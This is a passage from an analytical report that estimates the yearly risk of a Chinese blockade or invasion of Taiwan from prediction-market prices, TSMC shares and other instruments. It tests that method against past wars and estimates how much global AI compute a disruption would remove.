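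The prospect of support may matter more than the purchases. Taiwan's main index rose 4.94% on 9 November 2026 after the fund's committee authorised its executive secretary to intervene if necessary (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's Taiex Gains 4.94% After Fund Authorizes Possible Support*, 2026). But the index had fallen sharply over the previous week and might have rebounded anyway.

The government also restricted short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. On 9 November the regulator cut the daily limit on sell orders for borrowed shares from 30% of a share's average trading volume to 3%, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Tightens Short-Selling Rules After Sharp Market Decline* (2026). On 20 November it cut the limit to 1%. It also barred traders from shorting a share below its last closing price if the share had fallen 3.5% or more the day before, according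 to 信報財經新聞's *台灣明起推跌市後限制沽空等新措施托市* (2026).

The next day the regulator extended the price rule to all shares from 23 November and raised the minimum deposit for short sales from 130% to 150%. It also stopped accepting brokers' applications for new put warrants, which work much like put options, and urged institutions to stop lending shares, according to *대만, 증시 폭락에 비상⋯"전일 종가 미만 공매도 금지* (김, 2026). Brokers and futures firms could still sell short to hedge.

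These rules make it harder for a pessimist who owns no TSMC shares to push the price down. Pessimists who own shares can still sell them, and anyone can short the ADRs in New York, so the effect on the price is probably modest. If support and restrictions together raised TSMC's Taipei price by 5%, the true discount in early December would be 18.7% instead of 14.6%, and the hazard rate would be 1.2% a year instead of 0.9%. China Money Network reports that TSMC's ADRs gained about half as much as its Taipei shares in 2026. Local support for the Taipei price could explain the gap, but so could weaker foreign demand.

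The 10% limit that many funds place on a single company has the opposite effect. Phillip Wool of Rayliant Global Advisors said his fund held less TSMC than its benchmark because of such limits, although he liked the shares, according to China Money Network. Selling by such funds can make TSMC look cheap even if none of their managers is worried about China.

Restrictions on short selling may be tightest when analysts most want to use Taipei share prices to judge risk. In April 2025, the regulator imposed limits before Taiwan's market had reopened after a holiday and could react to American tariffs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan limits short selling as U.S. tariffs rock global markets* (2025). The regulator banned short selling of all shares in 1998, 2008 and 2015, and in 2022 its chairman listed geopolitical tension among the factors it considers, according to the Taipei Times (2022).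 A blockade scare would probably bring new restrictions within days, and Taipei prices would then understate the change in risk.

In late November 2026, the regulator's current chairman said the latest measures, including a $15 billion stabilisation fund, were temporary but he could not say how long they would last, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). When they end, TSMC's share price could fall even if the risk of war has not changed.

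### What thirty quiet years can show

China has not cut off Taiwan's exports in the three decades since the missile crisis of 1995–96, but this does not necessarily mean that people who paid for protection overpaid. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of 30 quiet years is 74%, and with a risk of 3% it is still 40%. The quiet record therefore favours 1% over 3% by less than two to one. It is stronger evidence against a constant 10%, which would give only a 4% chance, but the risk may have changed as China's forces grew.

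The profits from selling protection are equally misleading. Suppose a seller charges 3% of the insured amount each year when the true risk is 4%. The price is too low, yet the seller has a 29% chance of going 30 years without a claim. By then the premiums would total 90% of the insured amount, which is less than the payout for a single disruption.

Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, which in the early 1970s traded as though investors expected a devaluation that did not come until 1976. The problem also affects the evidence for risk premiums. The United States and China did not fight a war between 1984 and 2025, so the high returns that *Geopolitical Risk and Stock Returns* found after periods of tension may partly be compensation for the risk of a disaster that did not happen. Barro pooled the histories of many countries because few of them had enough disasters to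 study alone. No similar pool exists for attacks on the world's main producer of advanced chips.

### The readings side by side

The table lists each instrument's raw reading and the main reasons to adjust it. All rates are yearly. The last column gives a range for the real-world probability of a disruption.

| Instrument | Event it prices | Raw reading | Why it may be too high | Why it may be too low | Corrected range |
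|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket invasion contract, end of 2027 | Offensive to take any inhabited Taiwanese territory | 9.3% (29 July 2026) | Tied-up money, long-shot bias, risk premium, outlying islands | Leaves out blockades and quarantines; might not pay | 2–8% |
| Polymarket blockade contract, end of 2026 | Armed closure of main ports or airports for at least 24 hours | 15% (9 cents, 30 May 2026) | Short closures count; tied-up money | Leaves out some quarantines | None: only $537 had traded |
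| Kalshi travel-advisory contract, before January 2028 | "Do not travel" warning for all of Taiwan | 24% (36 cents, mid-May 2026) | War scares count; tied-up money | Might not pay | Loose upper limit only |
| TSMC shares | Anything that lowers the company's value | 0.9–2.1% (early December 2026, assuming an 80% loss) | AI and export worries, fund limits, risk premium | Investors who ignore war, state support, short-selling limits | 0–3% |
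| One-year TSMC put, strike 30% below the share price | Large fall in the ADR from any cause | At most 10.5% (17 March 2026, assuming an 80% loss) | AI crashes, dealers' costs, risk premium | Suspended trading or sanctions | 0–11% |
| South Korean CDS | Default by South Korea's government | 0.45% (4 March 2026) | Global market moves, risk premium | Most disruptions would not cause a default | 0–15% |
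| War-risk insurance on ships | Damage to or seizure of a ship | No quoted rate for Taiwan | Insurers' costs, minor incidents | Insurers can cancel within days | None |

For the invasion contract, correcting only for the cost of tied-up money gives a range of 4.8–10.0%. Dividing the low end by an *m* of 1.52 gives 3.2%. This falls to 2.1% under the earlier illustrative assumptions that three-quarters of offensives would reach the main island and 90% of those would stop chip exports for three months. The high end assumes no risk premium, since few people use a small betting market to insure a portfolio. The same assumptions about offensives reduce it from 10.0% to 6.8%, and adding one percentage point for long blockades and quarantines raises it to 7.8%.

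The low end of the range for TSMC's shares is zero because worries about AI could explain the entire discount. The high end starts from the 2.1% reading, which assumes that TSMC's usual price already contains a 15% discount. If investors holding a third of the money ignore the risk, the rate doubles to 4.2%, and correcting for the risk premium then lowers it to 2.8%. The rate could be higher if the assumed loss were smaller than 80%.

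The put's upper limit is 10.9% if buyers have a two-thirds chance of collecting and *m* is 1.52. South Korea's upper limit of 15% assumes that one disruption in 50 would cause a default. Both limits are too high to rule out any plausible estimate.

### Combining the readings

Averaging many readings normally reduces error, but only if their errors have different causes. On 6 November 2026, fear of new limits on American data centres pushed down chip shares around the world. Taiwan's main index lost 4.5%, while Japan's lost 6.0%, according to 김. A fall like this lowers TSMC's multiple, raises the price of its puts and can widen Asian CDS spreads, so an analyst might count one piece of AI news as three separate signs of war risk. A fund that tracks Taiwan's market also adds little independent evidence, because TSMC makes up more than 40% of the country's main index.

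A standard formula shows how much the overlap matters. If *n* readings are equally accurate and the errors in each pair have a correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent readings. With a correlation of 0.8, five readings are worth only 1.2.

Only the invasion contract and TSMC's shares give useful readings, because the others set upper limits that are too loose to help. For the contract, a risk-neutral rate of 7% is near the middle of the range that allows for tied-up money. Correcting for the risk premium lowers it to 4.7%, removing outlying islands and short interruptions lowers it to 3.2%, and adding half a point for blockades and quarantines raises it to 3.7%. For the shares, the middle of the raw range is 1.5%, or 1.0% after correcting for the risk premium.

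These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Before the correction for the risk premium, the 3.7% figure was 5.6%. If TSMC's shareholders believed the 5.6% rate would last and expected to lose 80% in a conflict, the shares would trade 47% below their conflict-free value. The shares trade at 15.8 times forward earnings, so a 47% discount implies that they would trade at almost 30 times without the threat from China. That is high but not absurd, since Texas Instruments traded above 30 times in 2025, so the share price does not rule out the contract's estimate.

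Alternatively, investors may expect the risk to fall after 2027. The 14.6% discount fits an annual risk of 5.6% until the end of 2027 and about 0.6% after that. But it is hard to see why the risk would fall by nearly 90% at the start of 2028, just before Taiwan's presidential election.

The contract deserves more weight because it specifically covers Chinese action. Interpreting its price doesn't require guessing what TSMC would be worth without the risk of conflict, and an AI slump should not affect whether it pays. But its market is small, and the price dates from July, before the autumn's patrols. If such contracts were poor predictors of past wars, it should get less weight.

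The next table shows the combined yearly probability of a disruption for different weights and levels of risk aversion.

| Weight on the invasion contract (the rest on TSMC's shares) | No risk premium | Risk aversion of 4 | Risk aversion of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| 75% | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

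With three-quarters of the weight on the contract and a risk aversion of 4, the combined estimate is 3.0% a year, or about 14% over five years if the rate stays constant. Applying the same weights to the two corrected ranges gives roughly 1.5–6.5% a year, or 7–29% over five years. This range depends on the assumptions above and is not a statistical margin of error. The earlier calculation from Continuum's scenarios gave 4.5% a year, and Metaculus' forecasts imply about 3–5% for an invasion. Both are above the central estimate but within the range. Metaculus' forecasts may not be fully independent of Polymarket's prices, since forecasters can look them up.

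A newer contract price could easily change the central estimate. If the end-2027 contract still cost 13 cents on 5 December 2026, instead of falling to 10 cents through the passage of time alone, the same calculation would give about 4% a year.

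## Checking the method against past wars

The combined estimate of 3.0% a year relies mainly on the price of one betting contract. Past wars help test how far to trust such prices. In most of those wars, investors saw some danger beforehand but reacted late, and they judged the likelihood of war better than its date.

### July 1914

The historian Niall Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, collected weekly bond yields from *The Economist* for the two months before the First World War. Fear of war should have lowered bond prices and so raised yields. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war five days later.

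| Government bond yield | 26 June | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.29% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.62% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.92% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 4.94% | 5.00% | 5.13% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |

These yields can be turned into rough changes in the probability of war by dividing the price change by the loss expected from a war, as in the Iraq study. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch predicted that a war would lower the price of securities by 25–50% (Ferguson 2005, *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*). For bonds with no repayment date, the rise in Austria's yield up to 24 July means a 5.8% fall in price. If war would cut prices by 25–50%, that fall implies that the probability of war had risen by 12–23 percentage points. The same calculation gives a rise of 3–5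 points for Germany and none for Britain, which entered the war 11 days later.

British bonds then lost 6.2% in a week, which implies a further rise of 12–25 points. But that range depends heavily on Bloch's guess. According to Ferguson, British bonds were down only 9.3% in isolated trades at the end of 1914. If investors had expected a loss that small, the 6.2% fall would imply a rise of about 67 points.

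The earliest warning came from shipping insurance premiums, which rose after the Austrian ultimatum. The Vienna stock exchange was the first to close, on 27 July, and London and New York closed on 31 July. London did not reopen until January 1915, so investors who had planned to sell at the first sign of war had only a few days to do it.

In *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006), Ferguson found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. He attributes this mainly to the growing separation of national bond markets, but says this cannot explain why London was so slow to react in 1914. By contrast, a study of bond prices by Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) suggests that regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans had led investors to begin anticipating major wars.

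### Bond prices around the Second World War

Investors in the 1930s remembered their losses from the First World War. German bonds began falling in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to slide in 1935. By 1938 money was leaving London for the United States. Ferguson suggests that investors priced in the war at least one year ahead, and perhaps as many as three. But the Depression had also led governments to default and restrict capital flows, so not all of the early decline in bond prices reflects fear of war.

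Frey and Kucher (2000), in *World War II as reflected on capital markets*, studied five countries' government bonds that traded in Switzerland in Swiss francs. They searched monthly prices for sudden shifts, allowing for movements in the overall Swiss bond market. Of the 16 political and military events they considered, only the outbreak of war in September 1939 coincided with a significant shift for all five countries.

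| Country | Shift in bond prices, September 1939 |
|---|---|
| Austria (by then part of Germany) | −46% |
| Germany | −39% |
| France | −25% |
| Belgium | −10% |
| Switzerland | +3% |

Falls this large may seem to contradict Ferguson's claim that investors had seen the war coming. But a price that already reflects a high probability of war can still fall a long way when war begins. In the one-period rule, the price just before the outbreak is *V* × (1 − *q* × *L*) and the price just after it is *V* × (1 − *L*), so

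fall at the outbreak = *L* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* × *L*)

A 39% fall fits either a 10% probability of war with a 42% loss or a 50% probability with a 56% loss. The whole Swiss bond market had also dropped sharply before the war. That shared decline may have reflected much of the anticipation of war, but Frey and Kucher's method removes it.

Taiwan's position is more like that of the small Nordic countries, each of which had a much stronger neighbour. Historians generally describe the German invasion of Denmark and Norway in April 1940 as a complete surprise. Waldenström and Frey (2006), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, looked for sudden changes in Nordic bond yields from 1938 to 1940 and found significant increases in perceived war risk around major events. Bond investors therefore seem to have been more worried than the histories suggest, although the method shows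 only when their fears grew, not how likely they thought war was.

Bond trading in Helsinki stopped on 11 October 1939, seven weeks before the Soviet attack. In the final weeks before the attack, Finland was sending some of its troops home, and most diplomats in Helsinki and Moscow did not expect the Soviet Union to use force. An analyst would have had no current bond price to compare with their opinion. Taiwan's limits on short selling in November 2026 were much milder than Helsinki's halt in trading.

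### Two centuries of conflicts

A few famous wars are too small a sample to establish a pattern. In *Market anticipations of conflict onsets*, Chadefaux (2017) used government bond yields to estimate the risk investors saw before conflicts between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk before a conflict and to react with surprise as soon as it began. They did not get better at anticipating conflicts over the two centuries. Wars involving democracies caused larger shocks, which would matter for a war involving Taiwan, the United States or Japan.

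Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023) argue in *Pricing Conflict Risk* that a price swing after violence starts does not show that investors had misjudged the risk, because conflicts are inherently hard to predict. They matched daily prices of government bonds with news reports of several hundred armed conflicts that began between 2004 and 2020. An abstract of the same study (Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera) reports that bond prices fell by an average of only 0.7 points after the start of a conflict involving a state. That average is weak evidence about Taiwan, since most armed conflicts of the past two decades were far smaller than a war between China and the United States would be.

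The objection to Chadefaux is sound, because investors who correctly put the probability of war at 10% would still be surprised if war broke out. But it does not show that investors judged the odds correctly, and repeated surprises are at least mild evidence that they underestimated the risk.

Military threats have lowered the bond prices of the threatened states but not of the states making the threats, according to *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses an index of foreign-currency bonds for more than 90 countries, built from over 300,000 monthly prices since 1822. The small change in China's credit default swap spread around the December 2025 exercises is therefore weak evidence that the risk to Taiwan was low. Credit default swaps on Taiwan would be more informative, but hardly anyone trades them.

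### Ukraine, February 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a demanding test because the preparations were visible. Russia had massed troops for months, and the American government had publicly warned that an attack could come within days. Tong (2022), a study of the war's effect on world markets, starts from the view that prices summarise what investors know about a war's disruptions before they occur.

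Russian shares did so only partly. The MSCI Russia index fell 560 points, or 60%, from its October 2021 high to the day of the invasion. It lost about 224 of those points before the last three days, 118 in the days just before the attack, and 218 on the day itself. Treating the October high as the index's value without a war gives the following probabilities.

| Time of reading | Fall from October high | Implied *q* with a 60% loss | Implied *q* with a 100% loss |
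|---|---|---|---|
| About three days before the invasion | 24% | 40% | 24% |
| Eve of the invasion | 37% | 61% | 37% |

The first loss is the fall up to the end of the invasion's first day. The second may be closer to what foreigners lost, since they soon could no longer sell. Both columns count the whole decline as war risk, but investors also faced rising American interest rates, so the true readings were probably lower.

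The rouble gave a similar signal, weakening from about 70 to the dollar in late October to about 81 on the eve of the invasion. It briefly reached about 90 the next day. Estimates of disaster risk based on how likely governments seemed to default performed worse, staying low for months and jumping only after the attack.

An investor who used Russian share prices would therefore have seen a serious danger in the final week, but would have had much less warning in the autumn. The calculation also uses the October high as its benchmark, which assumes that share prices reflected no war risk at that point. Estimates based on TSMC's share price have the same weakness.

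### Iran, February 2026

The American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026 tests prediction markets more directly, because Polymarket had listed contracts on a strike with 63 different deadlines. Fan and colleagues give the prices from one week earlier, 21 February. The last column shows these prices converted to a weekly rate for each period, as was done earlier for the Taiwan ladder.

| Deadline | Price on 21 February | Chance of a strike per week since the previous deadline |
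|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20% | 20% |
| 31 March | 63% | 16% |
| 31 December | 75% | 1% |

This was a good warning that a strike was likely within weeks, but not a good guide to the date. Eighteen contracts that would pay out because of the strike were still trading. Only eight of them cost more than 50 cents, and all eight had deadlines at the end of March or later.

The contract for 28 February traded near 60 cents on 30 January, then fell to 20 cents on 21 February and 7 cents the day before the strike. A constant risk of 3.1% a day would have produced almost the same prices: 60 cents, 20 cents and, with two days left, 6 cents. Traders seem to have kept roughly the same view of the daily risk all month, so the falling price reflected the shrinking time left for the contract to pay rather than a fading danger.

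They had also overestimated the risk of a strike. On 14 January the contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents, but it expired worthless.

Oil options could test whether the method also works for the economic disruption an attack might cause. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran, so a lasting closure should raise the oil price sharply. Call prices can put an upper limit on that risk, as put prices do for TSMC. Suppose, for illustration, that calls on oil with strikes of $120 and $130 cost $0.60 and $0.40. Ignoring interest, dividing the $0.20 difference by the $10 gap between the strikes gives an upper limit of 2% on the probability that oil ends above $130.

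If every closure would keep oil above $130 until the options expired, the chance of a closure would also be at most 2%. Given a 63% chance of a strike by the same date, traders would then have expected at most about 3% of strikes to lead to a lasting closure. The 2% limit would not hold if governments released enough oil from their reserves to keep the price down, or if the strait reopened before the options expired.

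### What the wider Polymarket record shows

The Iran strike was one of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that Fan and colleagues examined, including attacks, ceasefires, talks and sanctions. They dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the contract's rules. They counted an event as correctly predicted if the busiest contract that paid out on it had cost at least 50 cents beforehand. For comparison, they did the same for 51 central bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates traders know in advance.

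| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events correctly predicted | Central-bank decisions correctly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% (109 of the 193 with a contract trading) | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | Not given |
| One minute | 78% | Not given |

The average combines very different results for different types of event. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes. A Chinese blockade or invasion would be more like a strike than a summit. Heavier trading did not bring earlier warnings, so more money in the Taiwan contracts might not solve this problem.

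The deadline made a similar difference. One day before the event, the median price was 10 cents for contracts that expired within a day after it and 78 cents for contracts that expired at least 90 days after it.

Fan and colleagues also measured how much prices improved on simple forecasts that lacked the market's information. About one eighth of the improvement came from predicting when an event would happen, and the rest came from predicting whether it would happen at all. They could not rule out that the timing part was zero. A few large accounts profited from betting on dates, but forecasts based on their trades were no better than the current price.

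### Missed wars and false alarms

The 56% does not show that traders underestimate danger. Suppose traders give each of 100 crises a 30% chance of becoming a war, and 30 of them do. The prices were exactly right, yet a researcher who studied only those 30 wars would find that traders had put the chance of war below 50% every time. If the researcher studied only the other 70 crises, traders would seem to have paid for protection against wars that never came.

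Most of the historical evidence has this selection problem. Frey and Kucher studied a war that happened, as did everyone who has examined July 1914. Chadefaux covers many more conflicts, but only ones that occurred. He also points out that forecasting a war can prevent it, since governments may work harder to avoid a war they expect. If so, the wars investors predicted best would be missing from the record because they never started.

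The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 began with an American naval "quarantine" of an island and ended without nuclear war. American shares fell 1.85% on 22 October, before President Kennedy's speech announcing the quarantine, and about 2% the next day, according to Barry Eichengreen's comment on Ferguson's paper. If a nuclear war would have made American shares worthless, the two falls imply that its probability rose by about 4 percentage points. But Ferguson argues that investors saw no point in hedging against such a war, in which case the small falls are weak evidence of how likely they thought it was. Some of the fund managers who discussed Taiwan with Reuters in 2025 reasoned similarly.

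In another comment on the paper, Hélène Rey called for a count of both missed wars and false alarms across a larger sample. Fan and colleagues' data come close to this for recent events, because their deadline ladders include events that never happened. They checked which of 12,573 daily readings were followed by the event within a week. When a whole ladder implied a chance of at least 50%, the event followed 44.5% of the time. If those readings were well calibrated, the event would have followed at least half the time, so they slightly overstated the danger. Even so, they gave warning of only 18.8% of the events.

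*War Discourse and Disaster Premia* analyses seven million *New York Times* articles over 160 years and finds that American share returns tended to be higher after the newspaper wrote more about war. Either investors overreact to war scares or they demand a premium for holding shares through them. Both would make *q* higher than *p*. War coverage explains only 1.35% of the variation in later returns. But the period includes both world wars, so the result depends less on a lucky absence of disaster than results from studies that begin in the 1980s.

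### How closely these cases resemble Taiwan

No past case matches Taiwan in all the ways that affect prices. The table compares the main ones.

| Case | Visible preparation | Economies involved | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1914 | Mobilisation in the final days | Most of the world's leading economies | Large bond markets, which closed as war began |
| Finland, 1939 | Weeks of Soviet demands and Finnish mobilisation | One small economy and one large one | Bond trading stopped seven weeks before the attack |
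| Ukraine, 2022 | Months of troop movements | Russia, with about 2% of world output, and Ukraine, with far less | Busy trading in Russian shares until the invasion |
| Iran, 2026 | Weeks of public threats and military movements | The United States and Iran, which has under 1% of world output | Dozens of event contracts |
| Taiwan | Probably months for an invasion, but perhaps days for a quarantine | China, with about a sixth of world output, Taiwan and probably the United States | Busy trading in TSMC shares, but thin event contracts |

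Ukraine is the best guide to a full invasion of Taiwan, because China would also need to gather troops and ships where satellites could see them. If Taiwanese shares followed the same pattern, they might fall by a quarter before the last few days leading up to an invasion. Investors might wait longer to sell than they did over Ukraine, since China's trade with the rest of the world gives both sides more to lose. But many people before 1914 thought that economic ties made a great war irrational, and Ferguson's yields show the risk of relying on that argument.

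A quarantine or blockade could come with less notice. Chinese coast guard ships already patrol east of Taiwan, so the first visible change might be an order for a merchant ship to turn back. Prices would then have hours or days to move, as they did before many of the events in the Polymarket study.

### What to change in the estimate

This record does not justify correcting the estimated level of risk in either direction. Chadefaux's results suggest that investors are too calm before wars, while the Polymarket readings and the returns after war scares suggest that they are too fearful during crises. Damodaran expects the same pattern. Taiwan was closer to calm than to crisis in late 2026, which is a reason to take the upper half of the estimated range seriously. If prices understate the risk by half, the actual risk is 6.0% a year instead of 3.0%, which is still within the earlier range of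 1.5–6.5%.

In the Polymarket study, prices predicted whether events would happen with 28% less error than forecasts based only on how often such events occur, on a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes most. That supports keeping most of the weight on the invasion contract. However, the study includes no war between major economies, and the Taiwan contract trades thinly. Cutting the contract's weight from three-quarters to a half for these reasons would give an estimate of 2.3% a year.

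The case for changing the timing is stronger. When the latest-dated contract in a ladder implied a probability below 20%, prices were a worse guide to the event's date than a forecast that spread the risk evenly across days. Taiwan's ladder was below 20% in both May and July 2026, which is another reason to use one constant rate unless there is separate evidence about a particular year. At 3.0% a year, the chance of a disruption starting in any given week is about 0.06%.

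A low price on a contract about to expire is no reason to lower that rate, since the Iran contract cost 7 cents the day before the strike. A sudden jump in near-term prices would deserve attention, because roughly four in nine such jumps have been followed by an event. But about four in five events came without a jump, so a company that waits for one before stockpiling chips will probably be too late.

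## Translating a Taiwan disruption into lost compute

To use a 3.0% yearly chance of a disruption, someone forecasting AI also needs to know how much computing power the world would lose. AI chips already in data centres would keep running, so a disruption would reduce only new supply. But AI compute is growing so fast that the chips due for delivery over the next year will have more computing power than all the chips running today.

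### Installed compute and new supply

A simple model keeps the two apart:

next year's compute = surviving compute + new supply × (1 − share lost)

Suppose compute would normally triple in a year and no chips wear out. New supply is then twice the starting level. If a disruption removes 85% of that new supply, the world ends the year with 1 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.3 times its starting compute, instead of 3 times.

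Actual growth is a little slower. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, and that total capacity recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

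If the installed base of AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, the supply added over the next year equals 1.5 times the current base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the base at more than 15 million H100-equivalents (units of one Nvidia H100 chip) in early 2026. Growth of 2.6 times would bring it to about 39 million by the end of the year, and growth of 2.5 times would then add almost 60 million in 2027. If 85% of that new supply were lost, only about 9 million would be added in 2027.

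How much installed compute survives a year depends on how long chips last. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre, gives a useful life of one to three years. An AFP article on SpaceDaily reported that a Meta study found a yearly failure rate of 9% and that Nvidia defended a four-to-six-year life. The software engineer Sean Goedecke collects evidence for longer lives, including a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020.

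Epoch AI instead measured the time between a chip's release and its last known use in training one of the ten largest AI models. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs it studied from 2017 onwards. Those chips still worked at that age, but developers had moved to better ones, which they could not do in a shortage. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, likewise expects high hardware prices to keep old chips in service longer.

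Fast growth also means that few chips are old. If compute grows 2.5 times a year and every chip retires after four years, only about 4% of working compute retires in the next year. A three-year life raises this to 10%, and a two-year life to 29%. The table assumes 5%, except in the tripling example.

| Case | Compute after a year without a disruption (start = 1) | After losing 85% of new supply |
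|---|---|---|
| Tripling, no retirements | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 2.5-fold growth | 2.45 | 1.18 |
| Growth slows to 2-fold | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, 4.6-fold growth | 4.55 | 1.49 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of growth in capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in raw speed, so losing these chips would hurt the use of AI more than figures based on raw speed suggest.

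If chips lasted only two years, the world's AI compute in the 2.5-fold case would end at 0.94 times its starting level.

### Packaging is the hardest step to replace

The 85% figure starts from the roughly 90% of advanced packaging that TSMC does in Taiwan. If that stopped, few other places could package logic dies from Arizona and memory from South Korea.

Stocks of finished accelerators outside Taiwan would help briefly. No public count exists, but a month's supply when the disruption began would equal about 5% of the deliveries expected over the following year, enough to reduce a 90% loss to 85%. Large stocks are unlikely while buyers are short of chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that customers had told him chips, not electricity, were their bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

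Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from TSMC's first Arizona plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The second plant should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, and the third should start making 2-nanometre and finer chips by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date. President Trump said that day that the total investment was $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters it was still $265 billion (Coglianese, 2026, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*). The groundbreaking therefore did not change how much supply forecasters could expect.

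Even with modest output, Arizona could make many accelerators, because the four big American chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic in 2025. If Arizona had, for illustration, 4% of the world's advanced logic capacity and made only AI chips, it could have supplied a third of what they used that year, though their demand has grown since. Apple and others would have to give up their share of Arizona's output, and carmakers and phone makers would also bid for it. Industries that use chips directly account for almost $6 trillion of world output, according to Bloomberg Economics.

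But most of those dies would still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC began early construction work on its Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, and the plant is due by 2029. Meanwhile, TSMC will build three more packaging facilities at a site in Chiayi, Taiwan, where two already operate, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*. Until the Arizona plant opens, new American wafer plants will do little to protect the supply of AI chips.

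Intel has advanced packaging lines in the United States and Malaysia, and Samsung has some in South Korea. These lines are the most plausible source of early relief, though designers would have to adapt their chips to them. Moving production of the logic dies as well would take longer. According to Stratechery, getting a chip to work on another company's manufacturing process takes years.

If packaging stopped, South Korean memory would be plentiful at first, because memory makers would have no buyers for their HBM. The severe shortage that Matsuoka describes in 2026, with substantial new capacity arriving only in 2027–28, would become a glut within weeks. Server assembly is a smaller problem, because Taiwanese companies already do much of it in Mexico. They could finish servers for accelerators that had already left Taiwan, as long as they had enough Taiwanese-made boards and power supplies.

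### Imported fuel and the Hormuz crisis

Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. The law requires importers to store only about 11 days' supply of gas, although coal and oil stocks last longer. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity, so the government could keep the company's plants running for some time by cutting off other users. Chip plants also need imported chemicals and helium.

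The 2026 war in Iran put some of these supplies at risk. Qatar normally provides around a third of both Taiwan's gas and the world's helium, and its gas tankers leave through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* judged that a prolonged crisis there probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, though it could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

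TSMC's sales support that view. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was likely about NT$1.27 trillion ($39.6 billion), according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*, and TSMC reported record monthly revenue in November. Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, since prices may have risen, but a long power shortage would probably have noticeably reduced sales.

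A blockade would strain Taiwan's gas supply much more than the loss of one supplier. When one supplier fails, Taiwan can outbid other countries for gas from Australia or the United States, but a blockade would stop those shipments too.

### Losses under a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion

Because supply is growing, a stoppage late in the year would lose more compute than an equally long one early in the year. With 2.5-fold yearly growth, the first four months bring 24% of the year's new compute and the last four bring 44%. Chips take about 16 weeks to go from fabrication to shipment, so plants that have to start again with blank wafers would ship nothing for almost four months after reopening.

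The table gives illustrative losses from a disruption that starts at the beginning of the year, assuming that 90% of accelerator supply depends on Taiwan, a month's supply is in stock elsewhere, and deliveries return to their earlier growth path once production recovers. Without a disruption, compute would reach 2.45 times its starting level.

| Scenario | Share of the year's new supply lost | Compute after a year (start = 1) |
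|---|---|---|
| Quarantine that lets fuel through, with flights continuing | 0–5% | About 2.4 |
| Quarantine that cuts chip output by three-quarters for six months through fuel shortages | 29% | 2.0 |
| Four-month blockade, with partly finished chips intact | 16% | 2.2 |
| Four-month blockade that ruins partly finished chips | 43% | 1.8 |
| Year-long blockade | 85% | 1.2 |
| Invasion | 85%, with large losses in later years | 1.2 |

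The mildest quarantine would not amount to a disruption. It resembles a scenario by the China scholar Eyck Freymann, quoted in the newsletter Doomberg, in which China's steps against Taiwan "do not automatically rupture any supply chains".

A four-month blockade might do less lasting damage than the table suggests. If the plants had enough power, they could keep making chips and store them until the airports reopened. Buyers would then receive most of the year's supply, but late. With so little gas in storage, though, an analyst can't count on the plants having enough power.

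An invasion could leave the plants standing but idle. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason consider several ways this might happen. Taiwanese engineers could contaminate the optics of lithography machines or tamper with the masks that carry chip designs. Evacuating TSMC's most important specialists would also disable the plants, but Yadav and Reason think this is unlikely because someone would have to identify the right people and get them out during a war. They consider demolition less credible than sabotage. Even if China captured working plants, it would still need foreign suppliers to maintain the machines.

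### How long recovery would take

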